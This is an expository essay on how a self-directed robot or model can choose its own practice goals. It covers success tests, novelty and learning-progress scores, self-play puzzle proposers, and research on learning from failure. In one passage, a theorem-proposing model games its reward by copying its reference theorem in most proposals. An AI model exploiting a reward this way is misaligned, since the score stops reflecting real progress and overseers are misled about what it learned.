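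Tests like this are quick and hard to dispute, but they don't check how the state came about. If the cat knocks the ball into the drawer, the test still outputs 1. Rolf and Asada argue that a goal must always come with a way for the agent to detect the effects of its *own* actions, which a target state alone doesn't provide.

Stating the goal as a sentence and having a judge check the result is more flexible. For the goal "Put the ball in the drawer", a model that can read images receives pictures from before and after the attempt and judges whether the robot succeeded. This works for goals that are awkward to measure, such as "make the table look tidy". Zhang and colleagues use a visual judge when they have no usable predicate, and they count a program that crashes as a failure even if the final picture looks right. They list heavy reliance on such judges among the system's limitations.

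Even a fairly accurate judge can be misleading when a goal is hard. Suppose the robot succeeds in 5 of 100 attempts. The judge recognises all five but also passes 10% of the 95 failures, or about 9.5. Roughly two thirds of the reported successes are then false, and the robot may conclude that it has mastered the drawer.

The third option is a program that examines the whole attempt:

```
score(attempt):
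    t1 = first moment the gripper holds the ball
    t2 = first moment after t1 when the gripper is open
    t3 = first moment after t2 when the ball is still
    if t1, t2 and t3 all exist
       and t3 comes within 30 seconds of the start
       and the ball is inside the drawer at t3:
        return 1
    return 0
```

If the cat does all the work, t1 doesn't exist and the score is 0. (If the robot lets go in the wrong place and the cat knocks the ball into the drawer before it stops rolling, the program wrongly outputs 1 and needs another line.)

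Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, argue that people's goals often need this kind of description. One of their examples is Gareth Wild, who set out to park in every space of a supermarket car park. The final state shows only where the car is, so a test has to track the earlier visits.

Davidson and colleagues asked people to invent single-player games in a simulated child's bedroom, and translated 98 of them into programs by hand. Each program describes how to play and how to score, and can also specify how to set up the room and when the game ends. One game involved throwing a block from the rug onto the desk without leaving the rug or breaking anything on the desk. An interpreter follows a recording of someone's actions step by step and outputs the score. Where the interpreter couldn't be exact, they made it more likely to miss a real success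 than to count a false one, which seems the safer error for a robot that tries hard goals.

Programs have limits too. The researchers left out six games because the descriptions were unclear or incomplete, and they don't see an obvious way to turn "I want to do well in school" into a program. Someone also has to write the code. A language model could do this now, but its test might differ slightly from the intended goal.

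Programs are easy to modify, so they can also be used to generate new goals. Davidson and colleagues built a generator that mutates and recombines games, and keeps those that score well on features typical of human ones. A hundred people rated a sample, and gave the generated games about the same ratings as real games of a similar type. Raters found games of a type that no participant had invented less fun to play, and over a point less human-like on a five-point scale. Each part of these games tended to make sense, but the parts didn't always fit together. One game, for example, combined throwing a golf ball with placing blocks for no apparent reason.

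### Rejecting bad goals before trying them

A program can catch some bad goals before the robot moves. It can run each goal's test on the current scene and discard any goal that is already met, such as "cup on the table" when the cup is already there. It can also reject a goal whose test mentions an object that isn't in the scene.

Zhang and colleagues check some of their tasks quite thoroughly. The software confirms that every object and predicate exists, and allows one repair if something is wrong. It then sets up the simulation twice with different random seeds, and checks that every part of the goal produces an answer and that no objects start out badly overlapping. A task that fails goes back to the proposer without using up an attempt. A task that passes will run, but the robot may still be unable to complete it.

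Repetition is harder to catch. Software can easily spot that the robot has already tried "ball in the drawer", but it can miss that a prime-number checker and a perfect-number checker teach nearly the same thing, because their names differ. Impossible goals are harder still. If the planner finds no way to put the ball on the lamp, the goal may be impossible or the planner may not be good enough. Trying the goal doesn't always settle the question. If a robot fails four times to lift a tissue box, the box may be glued to the cabinet or the gripper may be closing slightly off centre.

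## Choosing which goal to pursue

Suppose five goals have passed every check, and the tabletop robot has a free hour, enough for about 120 attempts of 30 seconds each. The owner has left some rice in the cup, so there is something to pour. The robot has tried all five goals before and has an earlier and a more recent success rate for each goal, each based on 20 attempts.

| Goal | Earlier success rate | Recent success rate |
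|---|---|---|
| Push the ball | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Open the drawer | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Balance the cup on the ball | 0 | 0 |
| Catch the ball after an unpredictable bounce | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Pour from the cup | 0.80 | 0.60 |

A person looking at this table would probably send the robot to the drawer, where it is improving and still has some way to go. Pouring also deserves some time, because the robot is getting worse at it. The person would probably skip pushing, which the robot has mastered, and balancing the cup, which it has never managed. Practice won't help with the bounce, because the ball comes off the corner of the chest in a random direction. A good scoring rule should produce roughly the same priorities from the numbers in the table.

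### Random choice and novelty

The simplest rule gives each of n goals the same probability:

P(g) = 1/n

Giving every goal the same number of attempts requires no records, so faulty records can't affect the choice. In this example, 120 attempts are split among five goals, so each gets 24. The robot therefore spends 72 attempts on pushing, balancing and bouncing, from which it learns little.

An agent that chooses goals at random wastes more attempts as the share of useless goals grows. In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) trained an agent in a text game where it could pick up objects and grow plants and animals. Eighty percent of its goals were impossible, usually because the scene lacked something the agent needed. Only 0.1% involved growing a carnivore, the hardest kind of goal, so an agent choosing at random would try one about once in 1,000 attempts.

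A novelty rule favours goals the robot has rarely tried. One common version is

N(g) = 1/√(n_g + 1)

where n_g is the number of earlier attempts at goal g. The score is 1 for an untried goal, 0.5 after three attempts and 0.25 after fifteen. This gives the robot variety cheaply, since it only has to count attempts and can ignore how they went.

Ignoring the results is also the rule's main fault. The five goals on the table have each had 40 attempts, so they all score about 0.16. An untried goal such as "cup on the lamp" scores much higher, whether or not it is possible, and a language model that proposes goals can keep supplying untried ones by varying the details. The rule also moves the robot away from the drawer at the same rate whether the robot is improving or stuck.

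### Prediction error and the noisy television

Another approach is to practise where the robot's predictions are wrong. If p is the robot's predicted chance of success, and x is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the error can be scored as

e = (x − p)²

A large error suggests that the robot has misunderstood something and could correct it, but some errors never go away. If the robot predicts a 50% chance of catching the bounce, its error score is 0.25 on both the first attempt and the thousandth. An agent rewarded for prediction error may stay in front of a television showing random images because it will never learn to predict the next one. Schmidhuber's early curiosity design had this fault, which became widely known as the noisy-TV problem after work by Burda and colleagues in 2018.

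### Intermediate difficulty

If r is the recent success rate, a rule for intermediate difficulty is

F(g) = 4r(1 − r)

This value is 1 when r is 0.5 and falls to 0 when the robot always fails or always succeeds. The reasoning is that a robot has no successful movement to reinforce if it always fails, and nothing left to fix if it always succeeds.

The drawer and the bounce each score 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1. Pouring scores 0.96, pushing 0.19 and balancing 0. If the robot divides its 120 attempts in proportion to these scores, it spends about 38 of them on the bounce. More attempts wouldn't help, because they would only confirm that the drawer and the bounce both have a rate of 0.5.

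The noisy television has come back in a different form. When a robot's prediction p equals its true success rate r, its average squared error is

r(1 − r)² + (1 − r)r² = r(1 − r)

so the difficulty score is exactly four times the expected squared prediction error. Intermediate difficulty is a good guide when failures come from lack of skill and a poor one when they come from chance.

The robot system of Zhang and colleagues, called RATs, multiplies novelty by intermediate difficulty. For a proposed task τ, the score is

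score(τ) = N(τ) × 4r̄(1 − r̄)

N(τ) is the average of 1/√(N(o, s) + 1) over every pairing of an object o in the task with a skill s that the task needs, where N(o, s) is the number of earlier attempts with that pairing. The other term, r̄, is the average success rate of the required skills, adjusted with a Wilson bound for skills with few attempts.

The task "put the ball in the drawer" involves two objects and needs two skills, picking up and placing. Suppose the robot has picked up the ball 8 times and placed it 3 times, and has never picked up or placed the drawer. The novelty term is (0.33 + 0.5 + 1 + 1)/4 ≈ 0.71. If the adjusted success rates of the two skills are 0.8 and 0.4, r̄ is 0.6 and the difficulty term is 0.96, so the task scores about 0.68.

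This lets the system score a task it has never attempted, which a rule based on the task's own record can't do. But averaging the skills' success rates can be misleading. If picking up always works and placing never does, r̄ is 0.5 and the task gets the highest possible difficulty score, even though the robot can't do it. The novelty term also raises the score of pairings that make no sense, such as picking up the drawer. The system was using this rule when it chose the tissue box the robot couldn't lift.

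### Learning progress

Learning progress is the change in success over recent attempts. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner built it into a motivation system for robots in 2007, using the decrease in prediction errors. For goals, the simplest version is

LP(g) = r_recent − r_earlier

Ideally, the robot would choose goals by how much it will improve with further practice. It can't measure that in advance, so it uses its past improvement, called learning progress (LP), as a substitute. Many systems use the absolute value, |LP|, so that the robot gives a skill it is losing the same priority as one it is gaining.

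| Goal | 4r(1 − r) | LP | \|LP\| |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the ball | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |
| Open the drawer | 1.00 | +0.20 | 0.20 |
| Balance the cup on the ball | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Catch the bounce | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Pour from the cup | 0.96 | −0.20 | 0.20 |

Signed and absolute progress both separate the drawer from the bounce. Pouring ranks last by signed progress but ties with the drawer by absolute progress.

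In *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024) argue for absolute learning progress because an agent should return to a task when it starts to forget it or when the task changes, whereas signed progress would make it stay away. They cite an experiment in which people's exploratory responses rose from 5% to 40% within three or four trials of a change in the task, then slowly fell back. This fits absolute progress, but it would also fit plain prediction error. They also cite a more directly relevant study of mental arithmetic, in which absolute progress explained people's behaviour better than signed progress.

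The robot's better choice depends on why its pouring got worse. Practice should restore the skill if learning to open the drawer has overwritten part of it, but may not help if the rubber on the gripper is wearing out. Absolute progress doesn't distinguish between these cases, though the score returns to 0 after enough attempts at a steady, lower success rate.

Taking the absolute value also brings some noise back into the score. The bounce scores exactly 0 here only because the robot happened to catch 10 out of 20 both times. If the true chance of a catch is 0.5, the success rates in two sets of 20 attempts will differ by about 0.125 on average, which is more than half the drawer's score. Signed progress would average zero because the lucky and unlucky differences cancel. With 200 attempts in each set, the average absolute difference falls to about 0.04. The drawer's improvement, from 6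 successes to 10, could also be luck.

Another weakness of a learning-progress rule is that it gives a score of 0 to every goal the robot has never reached, including any it hasn't tried. Balancing the cup scores 0 whether it is impossible or two good attempts away from working. The rule therefore needs to be combined with some random choice. If the robot chooses at random 20% of the time and otherwise in proportion to absolute progress, the drawer and pouring get about 53 attempts each and the other three goals about 5 each, which seems a sensible way to spend the hour.

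### Estimating progress for thousands of goals

An agent can easily keep records for five goals, but the one that Gaven and colleagues trained had 25,000 goals and 500,000 attempts. Spread evenly, that is 20 attempts per goal over all of training, too few to show whether the agent is improving at any one of them. Testing every goal at regular intervals would be more accurate but would take a very large number of extra attempts.

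Gaven and colleagues instead trained a language model to predict the agent's chance of success from the text of the goal. The system saves old copies of this predictor, and the estimated progress is

|C_now(g) − C_earlier(g)|

where C_now is the current predictor and C_earlier is an older copy. The predictor learns which goals resemble each other, so a success at growing one plant also changes its estimates for other plants. The system chooses goals in proportion to estimated progress, with a share of random choices that falls from 100% to 20% during training.

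They compared the learned predictor with choosing goals at random, keeping a separate record for each goal, and keeping one record for each group of goals defined by an expert. Without expert groups, only the learned predictor enabled the agent to reach 90% success in every category. With expert groups, the agent learned faster still, but the expert had helped it a lot by putting all the impossible goals in their own group.

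The predictor also worked for goals the agent had never tried. Its estimates were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.09 for the expert groups and 0.53 for separate records, which start at 0 for every new goal. The agent was a small language model with 248 million parameters in a neatly structured text game, and Gaven and colleagues advise against generalising the results to real-world open-ended learning. The basic idea should still carry over to a robot whose goals are sentences, since skill at "open the drawer" and skill at "open the cupboard" probably improve together.

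### Expected prediction error

Gershman's score, the true value of a goal minus the agent's current estimate, comes from adding up the prediction errors the agent can expect while pursuing it. These errors have a sign, so doing better than expected counts in a goal's favour and doing worse counts against it. At each step, the error is

δ_t = R_g(s_t) + γV̂_g(s_{t+1}) − V̂_g(s_t)

where V̂_g is the agent's current estimate of the value of a state when its goal is g. The score is the discounted sum:

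U_g(s) = E[δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + …], starting from s₀ = s

Most of this sum cancels. The first error contains +γV̂_g(s₁), and the second, after multiplication by γ, contains −γV̂_g(s₁). The same happens at every later step, as long as the agent doesn't update its estimates in the meantime. What remains is

U_g(s) = V_g(s) − V̂_g(s)

A mastered goal therefore scores 0.

Suppose the robot's estimates are still the earlier success rates, the recent rates are the true ones, and there is no discounting. The drawer then scores 0.50 − 0.30 = +0.20, pouring scores −0.20, and everything else, including the bounce, scores 0. Signed learning progress gives the same numbers, which is expected because, as Gershman notes, prediction errors on the way to a goal approximate the rate at which its value is changing.

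One difficulty is that the robot doesn't know the true value. If it did, it would correct its estimate and the score would be 0. It has to predict its own errors, perhaps from how its estimates for similar goals have changed.

The rule also discourages the robot from trying goals it is overconfident about. Gershman considers this realistic for people. People at risk of Huntington's disease, for example, tend to underestimate their risk and avoid genetic testing. But it is questionable for a robot. A robot that wrongly believes it can pour successfully 80% of the time should probably discover its mistake before its owner asks for a drink.

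Gershman also considers a mixture of value and expected prediction error:

αV_g + (1 − α)U_g = V_g − (1 − α)V̂_g

With α = 0.2, the drawer scores 0.26 and pushing the ball scores 0.19, up from 0. Even a small weight on value therefore makes a mastered goal nearly as attractive as one the robot is still learning.

### Which tasks people choose

People also have to choose what to practise, and psychologists have tested whether learning progress guides their choices. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) analysed data from 382 adults who played an online game with four families of monsters. On each turn, a player chose a family, saw one of its monsters, guessed which of two foods it liked, and learned whether the guess was right. In the easiest family, one visible feature determined the answer. The next added an irrelevant feature,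 and the third required combining two features. In the fourth, the answers were random, so players could not learn to predict them, as with a noisy television.

After 15 compulsory turns with each family, players had 250 free turns. The researchers told one group to learn as much as possible for a test and let the other group play however they liked. Those who expected a test spent 37% of their turns on the random family, compared with 23% for the other group. They learned slightly more on average, but the instruction also seems to have led many of them to work hard at something that couldn't be learned.

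Ten and colleagues then fitted a formula to each person's choices:

U = w_PC × PC + w_LP × LP

PC is the proportion correct over the last 15 turns with a family, and LP is the change in performance between the two parts of those 15 turns. The weights vary from person to person. The full formula predicted choices better than PC or LP alone for 71% of the players who expected a test and 74% of the others, even after it was penalized for its extra weight.

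Ten and colleagues also compared players whose choices mainly followed learning progress with players mainly drawn to families where they made many mistakes. Of those who followed progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those drawn to mistakes. The theory predicts this difference, but the researchers grouped the players afterwards, so the experiment doesn't show that following progress caused the better learning.

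Learning progress helps to predict what most people choose, but not everyone prefers tasks on which they are improving. The average normalised weight on learning progress was only 0.08 in one group and 0.06 in the other, with a standard deviation of about 0.64. Many people must therefore have had negative weights, which means that they tended to leave families on which they were improving.

Young children show a similar mixture. Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, recruited 102 children and analysed data from 87 of them. Three characters hid behind a hedge on a touchscreen, and the child tapped where they thought a character would reappear. Each character had favourite hiding places, with some random variation, and sometimes moved to a new one. Children could switch characters whenever they liked and received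 no reward for finding them. They played for about four minutes on average.

The researchers measured error as the distance between the tap and the character, and learning progress as the decrease in error from one turn to the next. When children switched characters, they tended to pick ones they had played with less and ones for which a model of their learning predicted more progress. The odds ratio for predicted progress was 1.42, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.99. An odds ratio of 1 means no effect, so the effect could be very small. Predicted error had no clear effect.

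As a group, the children did not get significantly better at the game, which makes it harder to claim that learning progress guided them. Those who did improve were more likely to stay with a character while they were making progress. For those who didn't improve, the estimate was in the opposite direction, suggesting that they were more likely to leave while making progress. Poli and colleagues suggest that these children may have been looking for something that contradicted what they already knew, or may have preferred the familiar.

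The evidence from adults is a little more consistent. In an earlier experiment by Poli, Meyer and colleagues (*Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*), adults were more likely to stay with a sequence of events while they were learning to predict it. Expected progress and novelty both influenced what they chose next.

### Rewarding a model for the tasks it proposes

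So far, the robot has chosen from a list of goals that another component produced. A designer can also use the score to train that component to propose better goals. The score then acts as a reward that shapes the choice of goals, and Sloman's minimal design has no such reward.

Campero, Raileanu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with AMIGO*, trained two neural networks in small grid worlds with keys, doors and balls. A "teacher" named a square, and a "student" had to change what was on that square, for example by moving there or picking up a key. If t⁺ is the number of steps the student needed and t* is a threshold, the teacher's reward was

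+α if t⁺ ≥ t*, and −β if t⁺ < t* or the student never succeeded

The threshold, t*, rose by one step whenever the student succeeded ten times in a row, taking more than t* steps each time, so the teacher had to keep finding harder goals. On some of the hardest tasks, this was the only method tested that earned any reward from the task itself. Adding a reward for goals the teacher had rarely proposed didn't improve performance. One weakness of the rule is that a long walk across an empty room counts as a hard goal.

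Language models made it possible to propose much more varied tasks. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a single model both to write programming puzzles and to solve them. A puzzle might ask for a program's output, for an input that produces a certain output, or for a program that fits some examples. If r̄ is the model's success rate over several attempts at a puzzle, its reward for proposing the puzzle is

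0 if r̄ is 0 or 1, and 1 − r̄ otherwise

The formula gives the highest rewards to puzzles that the model barely solves, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. A puzzle solved in one attempt out of eight earns 0.875, while one solved in four out of eight earns 0.5.

The method has some protection against noise. The software runs each proposed program twice and rejects it if the outputs differ. This catches most programs that use random numbers, although one that flips a single coin would pass half the time. The tabletop robot has no equivalent test, because it can't throw the ball at the corner exactly the same way twice.

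Training the model to propose puzzles as well as solve them raised its average score on coding and mathematics tests only slightly, from 45.4 to 46.8.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, used separate models, a Challenger that writes mathematics problems and a Solver that attempts them. Nobody supplies the correct answers, so the system treats the Solver's most common answer as correct. If p̂ is the share of ten attempts that give this answer, the Challenger's reward is

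1 − 2|p̂ − ½|

minus a penalty for writing many similar problems. This is another rule for intermediate difficulty, with a sharp peak at one half instead of a smooth one.

Huang and colleagues justify the rule by showing mathematically that the distance between the Solver's current behaviour and the best possible behaviour is at least p̂(1 − p̂)/(2β²), where β is a constant. This lower bound is largest at p̂ = ½, but it guarantees only that there is something to learn there, and there could be just as much to learn at other values of p̂. The result also assumes that the reward depends on the answer. If a robot catches half its bounces whatever it does, p̂ is still ½ but the robot has nothing to learn.

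Training the Challenger with this reward helped at first. An 8-billion-parameter Solver's average score on seven mathematics tests rose from 48.6 to 52.1 with problems from an untrained Challenger, and to 53.7 with problems from a trained one. Training the Challenger made a larger difference for a 4-billion-parameter model. But with more rounds of training, performance fell in every size of model Huang and colleagues tracked, after one round for the smallest and three for the largest. As the problems got harder, the Solver's most common answer was wrong more often, and the share of correct answers in the training data fell from 79% to 63% over three rounds. The researchers doubt that this fully explains the decline.

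*Explorer-Zero* (2026) still uses success rates, which it estimates from eight attempts per task, and it gives no reward for tasks whose completion the software can't check. But several other systems from 2026 add to success rates or replace them. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) adds a third role, a Guide that judges the quality of each proposed problem. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) rewards problems with an informative structure and reports better results than with a reward based on success rates. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) says the R-Zero score is often an unreliable proxy for whether a model is learning to use tools.

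*CompassPlay* (2026) points out that two tasks with the same success rate can exercise different skills and differ in how much they teach. An earlier system, SOAR, addresses this by measuring learning progress directly. It trains a copy of the solver on some proposed tasks and measures how much the copy improves, which takes a lot of compute. In one comparison, 20 steps of this method took 109 GPU-hours, while 200 steps of CompassPlay's method took 95.

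CompassPlay estimates the benefit without training a copy. For each task, the software computes a gradient, which is the direction in which training on that task would change the solver's parameters. It does the same for a set of reference problems that represent the abilities the designer wants. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the two directions:

r = cos(g_task, g_ref)

A task's score is close to 1 if training on it would change the solver in much the same way as training on the reference problems, and about 0 if the two are unrelated. Only tasks that the solver sometimes solves and sometimes fails are eligible.

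With 32 mathematics problems as the reference, this beat the Absolute Zero reward by 1.5 percentage points on coding tests and 2.7 on mathematics tests. In the same experiments, the Absolute Zero reward did no better on mathematics than leaving the proposer untrained (47.7 versus 48.0), although the untrained version had only one run.

The new score can also be exploited. In a version for proving theorems, the proposer could see its reference theorem and learned to copy it. By the 75th round, 96% of its eligible proposals were near-copies. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty suppressed the copying.

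The larger obstacle for the tabletop robot is the reference set, because someone has to know which abilities will matter in order to choose it. The owner has assigned no tasks and may not know what they will want next week. Without a reference set, the robot can still measure progress on its own goals, but it could spend an hour getting steadily better at spinning the cup on its rim, a skill the owner may never need.

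## When failing teaches more than succeeding

The tabletop robot will miss many of its goals, however it chooses them. At a success rate of one half, about 60 of its 120 attempts in the free hour will fail. If the robot learns more from a failure than from a success, those 60 attempts are the most useful part of the hour, and a designer should make sure the robot fails often enough.

### The argument for failure

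An agent plans with some model of what its actions do. If a plan works, the model was good enough for that purpose, so the agent has no reason to change it and any errors in it remain. If the plan fails, some part of the model is probably wrong, and the agent has a chance to find and correct that part.

In *Negative Expertise* (1994), the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky similarly proposed that much of what experts know is what *not* to do. For example, someone leaving a room doesn't even consider jumping out of the window. Such knowledge is hard to study because it never appears in behaviour. An agent needs a lot of it because, as Minsky points out, evolution has already brought each animal close to a local optimum, where most changes make things worse.

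He ends by asking, though, among other things, whether people learn more from negative than from positive reinforcement. He also thinks smart problem-solvers stand out by how few trials they need to succeed. On that view, failures are valuable mainly because they prevent later ones.

People also tend to share their failures less than their successes, even when the failures contain more information. *Hidden failures* (Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach, 2020) found this in five studies with 1,238 participants.

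The cognitive scientist Roger Schank based a theory of learning on what he called expectation failure. People follow mental scripts for familiar events such as a meal in a restaurant, and Schank (1996), in *Information Is Surprises*, holds that scripts are interesting when they fail. If the waiter doesn't bring the food, the customer has to work out why. Another of his examples is extraordinarily good food. His claim is about wrong predictions, so it also applies to a robot that gets the ball into the drawer after expecting to miss.

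Sloman's minimal design doesn't depend on any of this. His agent learns as a side effect of pursuing its goals, which requires only that attempts teach it something, whether they succeed or fail.

### Information in a single outcome

Information theory gives a way to measure surprise. If an outcome had probability p, learning that it happened provides

I = −log₂ p

bits of information. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

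| Chance of success | Bits from a success | Bits from a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.15 |

A failure is more informative than a success only if the agent expected to succeed. For example, the robot has failed to balance the cup on the ball in all 40 of its attempts, so a standard estimate of its chance of success is (0 + 1)/(40 + 2), or about 2.4%. One more failure would provide only 0.03 bits of information. Agents expect to fail at many exploratory goals, because an agent with nothing to lose can try things that probably won't work.

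If the robot instead chooses goals of intermediate difficulty, its successes and failures are about equally informative, and it gets more information overall. Ten attempts at a success rate of 0.9 provide about 4.7 bits on average, 3.3 of them from the one expected failure. Ten attempts at a success rate of 0.5 provide 10 bits, half of them from successes. Choosing goals by how informative their failures would be is therefore a poor way to find the most informative goals.

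These figures measure how surprising an outcome is, not how much the robot can learn from it. Catching the ball after a random bounce provides one bit every time, but the robot gets no better at it. A more useful measure is how much an outcome reveals about something that stays the same, such as whether the robot's way of gripping the ball works.

### A plan with four steps

Suppose the robot's plan for the drawer has four steps: reach, grip, carry and release. For each step it has a method that either works or doesn't, and it is 84% confident in each method, independently of the others. The ball ends up in the drawer only if all four methods work, so the chance of success is 0.84⁴, or about 50%.

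The robot's uncertainty about one method is

H = −0.84 log₂ 0.84 − 0.16 log₂ 0.16 ≈ 0.63 bits

which makes about 2.5 bits for all four. If the ball goes in, every method works and the uncertainty falls to 0.

If the ball misses and the robot learns nothing else, its uncertainty rises. Fifteen combinations of working and broken methods are still possible, and the ones with broken methods are now more likely. The chance that any particular method is broken doubles, from 16% to about 32%. The result of the attempt provides one bit on average, so the remaining uncertainty must average 2.5 − 1 = 1.5 bits. A success happens half the time and leaves no uncertainty, so a failure must leave about 3.1 bits.

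The robot isn't worse off for this, because it was too confident before. But it can't do much if it knows only that something went wrong somewhere.

Now suppose the robot has a camera and can see which step went wrong first. If the ball slips out of the gripper while the arm is moving, reaching and gripping worked, carrying didn't, and releasing remains untested. (This assumes the robot doesn't mistake a weak grip for a bad carrying movement, which a real robot easily could.)

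| What the robot learns | Chance | Information (bits) | Uncertainty left (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ball went in | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0 |
| The ball missed | 0.50 | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| Reaching failed | 0.16 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| Gripping failed | 0.13 | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Carrying failed | 0.11 | 3.1 | 0.6 |
| Releasing failed | 0.09 | 3.4 | 0 |

Finding the broken step cuts the average uncertainty after a failure from 3.1 bits to 1.1. Such a failure teaches the robot more than a success does if we measure how much its beliefs change, which is about 3 bits on average compared with 1. But a success settles more of the robot's questions, unless the last step is the broken one. In that case, the robot knows the status of all four methods after failing, just as it would after a success, and has also corrected a false belief.

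A bare failure is even harder to interpret when a task has more steps. *Learning from Failure Is Like Learning from Unsolicited Advice* (Fishbach, 2026) similarly gives a multi-step mathematics problem as a case where success may provide more information than failure.

### When a failure is worth more

Two pieces of information can have the same number of bits and still differ in value. Fishbach describes a game with three boxes, which in one example contain a win of $0.80, a win of $0.20 and a loss of $0.20. Before choosing, players can learn which box has the small win or which has the loss. Either clue identifies one box out of three, so each provides about 1.6 bits.

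A player who knows where the loss is can pick one of the other boxes and win $0.50 on average. A player who knows where the small win is can win at most $0.30 on average, by picking one of the other two. About a third of the players still preferred to know where the small win was. The game is an example of Minsky's negative knowledge, since the better clue is about what to avoid.

The clue about the loss is worth more because it leads to a better decision. By the same reasoning, the robot should value a failure when it leads to a better decision. Suppose the owner will later ask the robot to put away n balls, and it has to commit to one method for all of them. Its plan for the drawer either always works or never does, and the robot's confidence that it works is p. The robot also has a slower method that works with probability a. Without a practice attempt, the robot would use the plan if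 p is greater than a and the slower method otherwise.

If a practice attempt fails, the robot loses the equivalent of c balls, and it finds and repairs the fault with probability q. The table shows how many extra balls the robot can expect to put away because of what it learned.

| Before the attempt | Gain from a success | Gain from a failure |
|---|---|---|
| The robot would have used the plan (p > a) | 0 | n(q + (1 − q)a) − c |
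| The robot would have used the slower method (p < a) | n(1 − a) | nq(1 − a) − c |

With n = 10, a = 0.6, q = 0.5 and no penalty for failing, a failure is worth 8 balls if the robot was confident in the plan, while a success is worth nothing because the robot would have used the plan anyway. If the robot doubted the plan, a success is worth 4 balls and a failure only 2. In that case, a failure can never be worth more than a success, however good the robot is at finding faults.

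The claim therefore holds when the agent expected to succeed, can find out what went wrong, and loses little by failing. Finding the fault matters most when there is no good alternative. If a is 0, the gain from a failure is nq − c, so a robot that can't locate the fault gains nothing. The size of the loss matters too, since breaking a glass is more serious than dropping a ball. If a failure is as bad as leaving nine balls on the table, even the confident robot would have been better off succeeding.

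The robot can choose what to attempt but not whether it succeeds, so a designer who wants a useful hour of practice should care more about the expected gain from each attempt than about which outcome teaches more. At p = 0.9, the valuable failure happens once in ten attempts, so the expected gain is 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 balls. At p = 0.5, a failure teaches only half as much as a success, but the expected gain is higher, at 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 3 balls.

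### Bad luck and good luck

Real plans also fail by chance. Suppose a working plan fails 20% of the time through bad luck and a broken one succeeds 5% of the time through good luck. If the robot was 90% confident in its plan, one failure should lower its confidence to

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 0.65

The robot should still believe that the plan works. After a second failure in a row, its confidence should fall to about 0.29. High confidence makes a failure more surprising, but it also makes bad luck a more plausible explanation, so the robot often needs to fail twice before it learns much.

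Good luck can also mislead the robot. If the cat knocks the ball into the drawer and the test outputs 1, the robot has no reason to look for a fault in its plan. Chen, Jeong and Rigolizzo (2026), in *Learning in a noisy world*, predict that lucky successes harm people's learning more than unlucky failures do, especially early on. They propose experiments to test this, and so far have reported two pilot studies of what people believe.

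In one study, 45% of 200 people thought that failing with a good strategy was more common than succeeding with a bad one, while 36% thought the opposite. In the other, 412 people read the same message asking a seller for a 20% discount. Those who heard that the message had worked rated it as more informative about how to negotiate than those who heard that it had failed (3.46 versus 2.71 on a five-point scale). They also felt more certain that they knew the reason for the outcome. This could be a bias, but if sellers rarely give such discounts, a success really is more informative.

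### Experiments with two possible answers

Psychologists have tried to compare learning from success and failure while keeping the information from each equal. In *Not Learning From Failure*, Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2019) gave 1,674 people questions with two possible answers. Participants guessed, heard whether they were right or wrong, and later took a test on the same material. With only two options, they could work out the correct answer from either kind of feedback.

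In experiments by Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach, people learned less from failure than from success. Chicago Booth reports that telemarketers who were told they had answered customer-service questions correctly later got 62% right, compared with 48% for those told they had answered incorrectly. In a version with unfamiliar symbols, the scores were 80% and 59%. Participants learned equally well from other people's successes and failures, so the researchers concluded that people stop paying attention when they fail because their own failure threatens their self-esteem.

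Spiller (2025), in *Commentary on Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2019)*, found a serious problem with the symbol task. Suppose a participant guesses that the first of two symbols represents an animal. The later test asks which symbol represents a non-living object. A participant who ignored the feedback and still thinks the first symbol looks like an animal will choose the second. That answer is correct if the feedback was "right" and incorrect if it was "wrong", even though the participant learned nothing from it.

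Spiller's model has three quantities. The average probability of learning from feedback is λ, the extra probability of learning from success is δ, and ρ is the probability that someone who has *not* learned answers consistently with their first guess. Then

P(correct after success) = (λ + δ) + (1 − λ − δ)ρ

P(correct after failure) = (λ − δ) + (1 − λ + δ)(1 − ρ)

and the difference between them is

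(2ρ − 1)(1 − λ) + δ

The experiments measure this difference, but it can be positive even when δ is 0. Scores of 85% and 65%, for example, could come equally well from a group that learns more from success (λ = 0.5, δ = 0.2, ρ = 0.5) or from one that learns the same amount from success and failure but tends to answer consistently (λ = 0.5, δ = 0, ρ = 0.7).

To show that this could happen in practice, Spiller gave 395 people the symbol task without feedback, so they could not learn the answers. Afterwards, he randomly labelled each person a "success" or a "failure" and scored them accordingly. Their answers were consistent 88% of the time, so the "success" group scored 86% and the "failure" group 11%.

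The original scores of 80% and 59% require much less consistency. If people learned equally from success and failure, ρ would have to be only about 0.67. Spiller also ran versions with real feedback, using symbols that led people to repeat their first choice instead of switching. The effect reversed, and people appeared to learn less from success than from failure. Loss of attention after failure doesn't explain that reversal.

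In their *Reply to “A Tendency to Answer Consistently Can Generate Apparent Failures to Learn From Failure”*, Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach agree that consistency explains the results of some experiments of this kind, but not of their original ones. They argue that some forms of consistency require people to think they should stick to their first intuition instead of updating it. Fishbach's later review lists two obstacles to learning in this task, the tendency to stay consistent and the wish to avoid unpleasant information.

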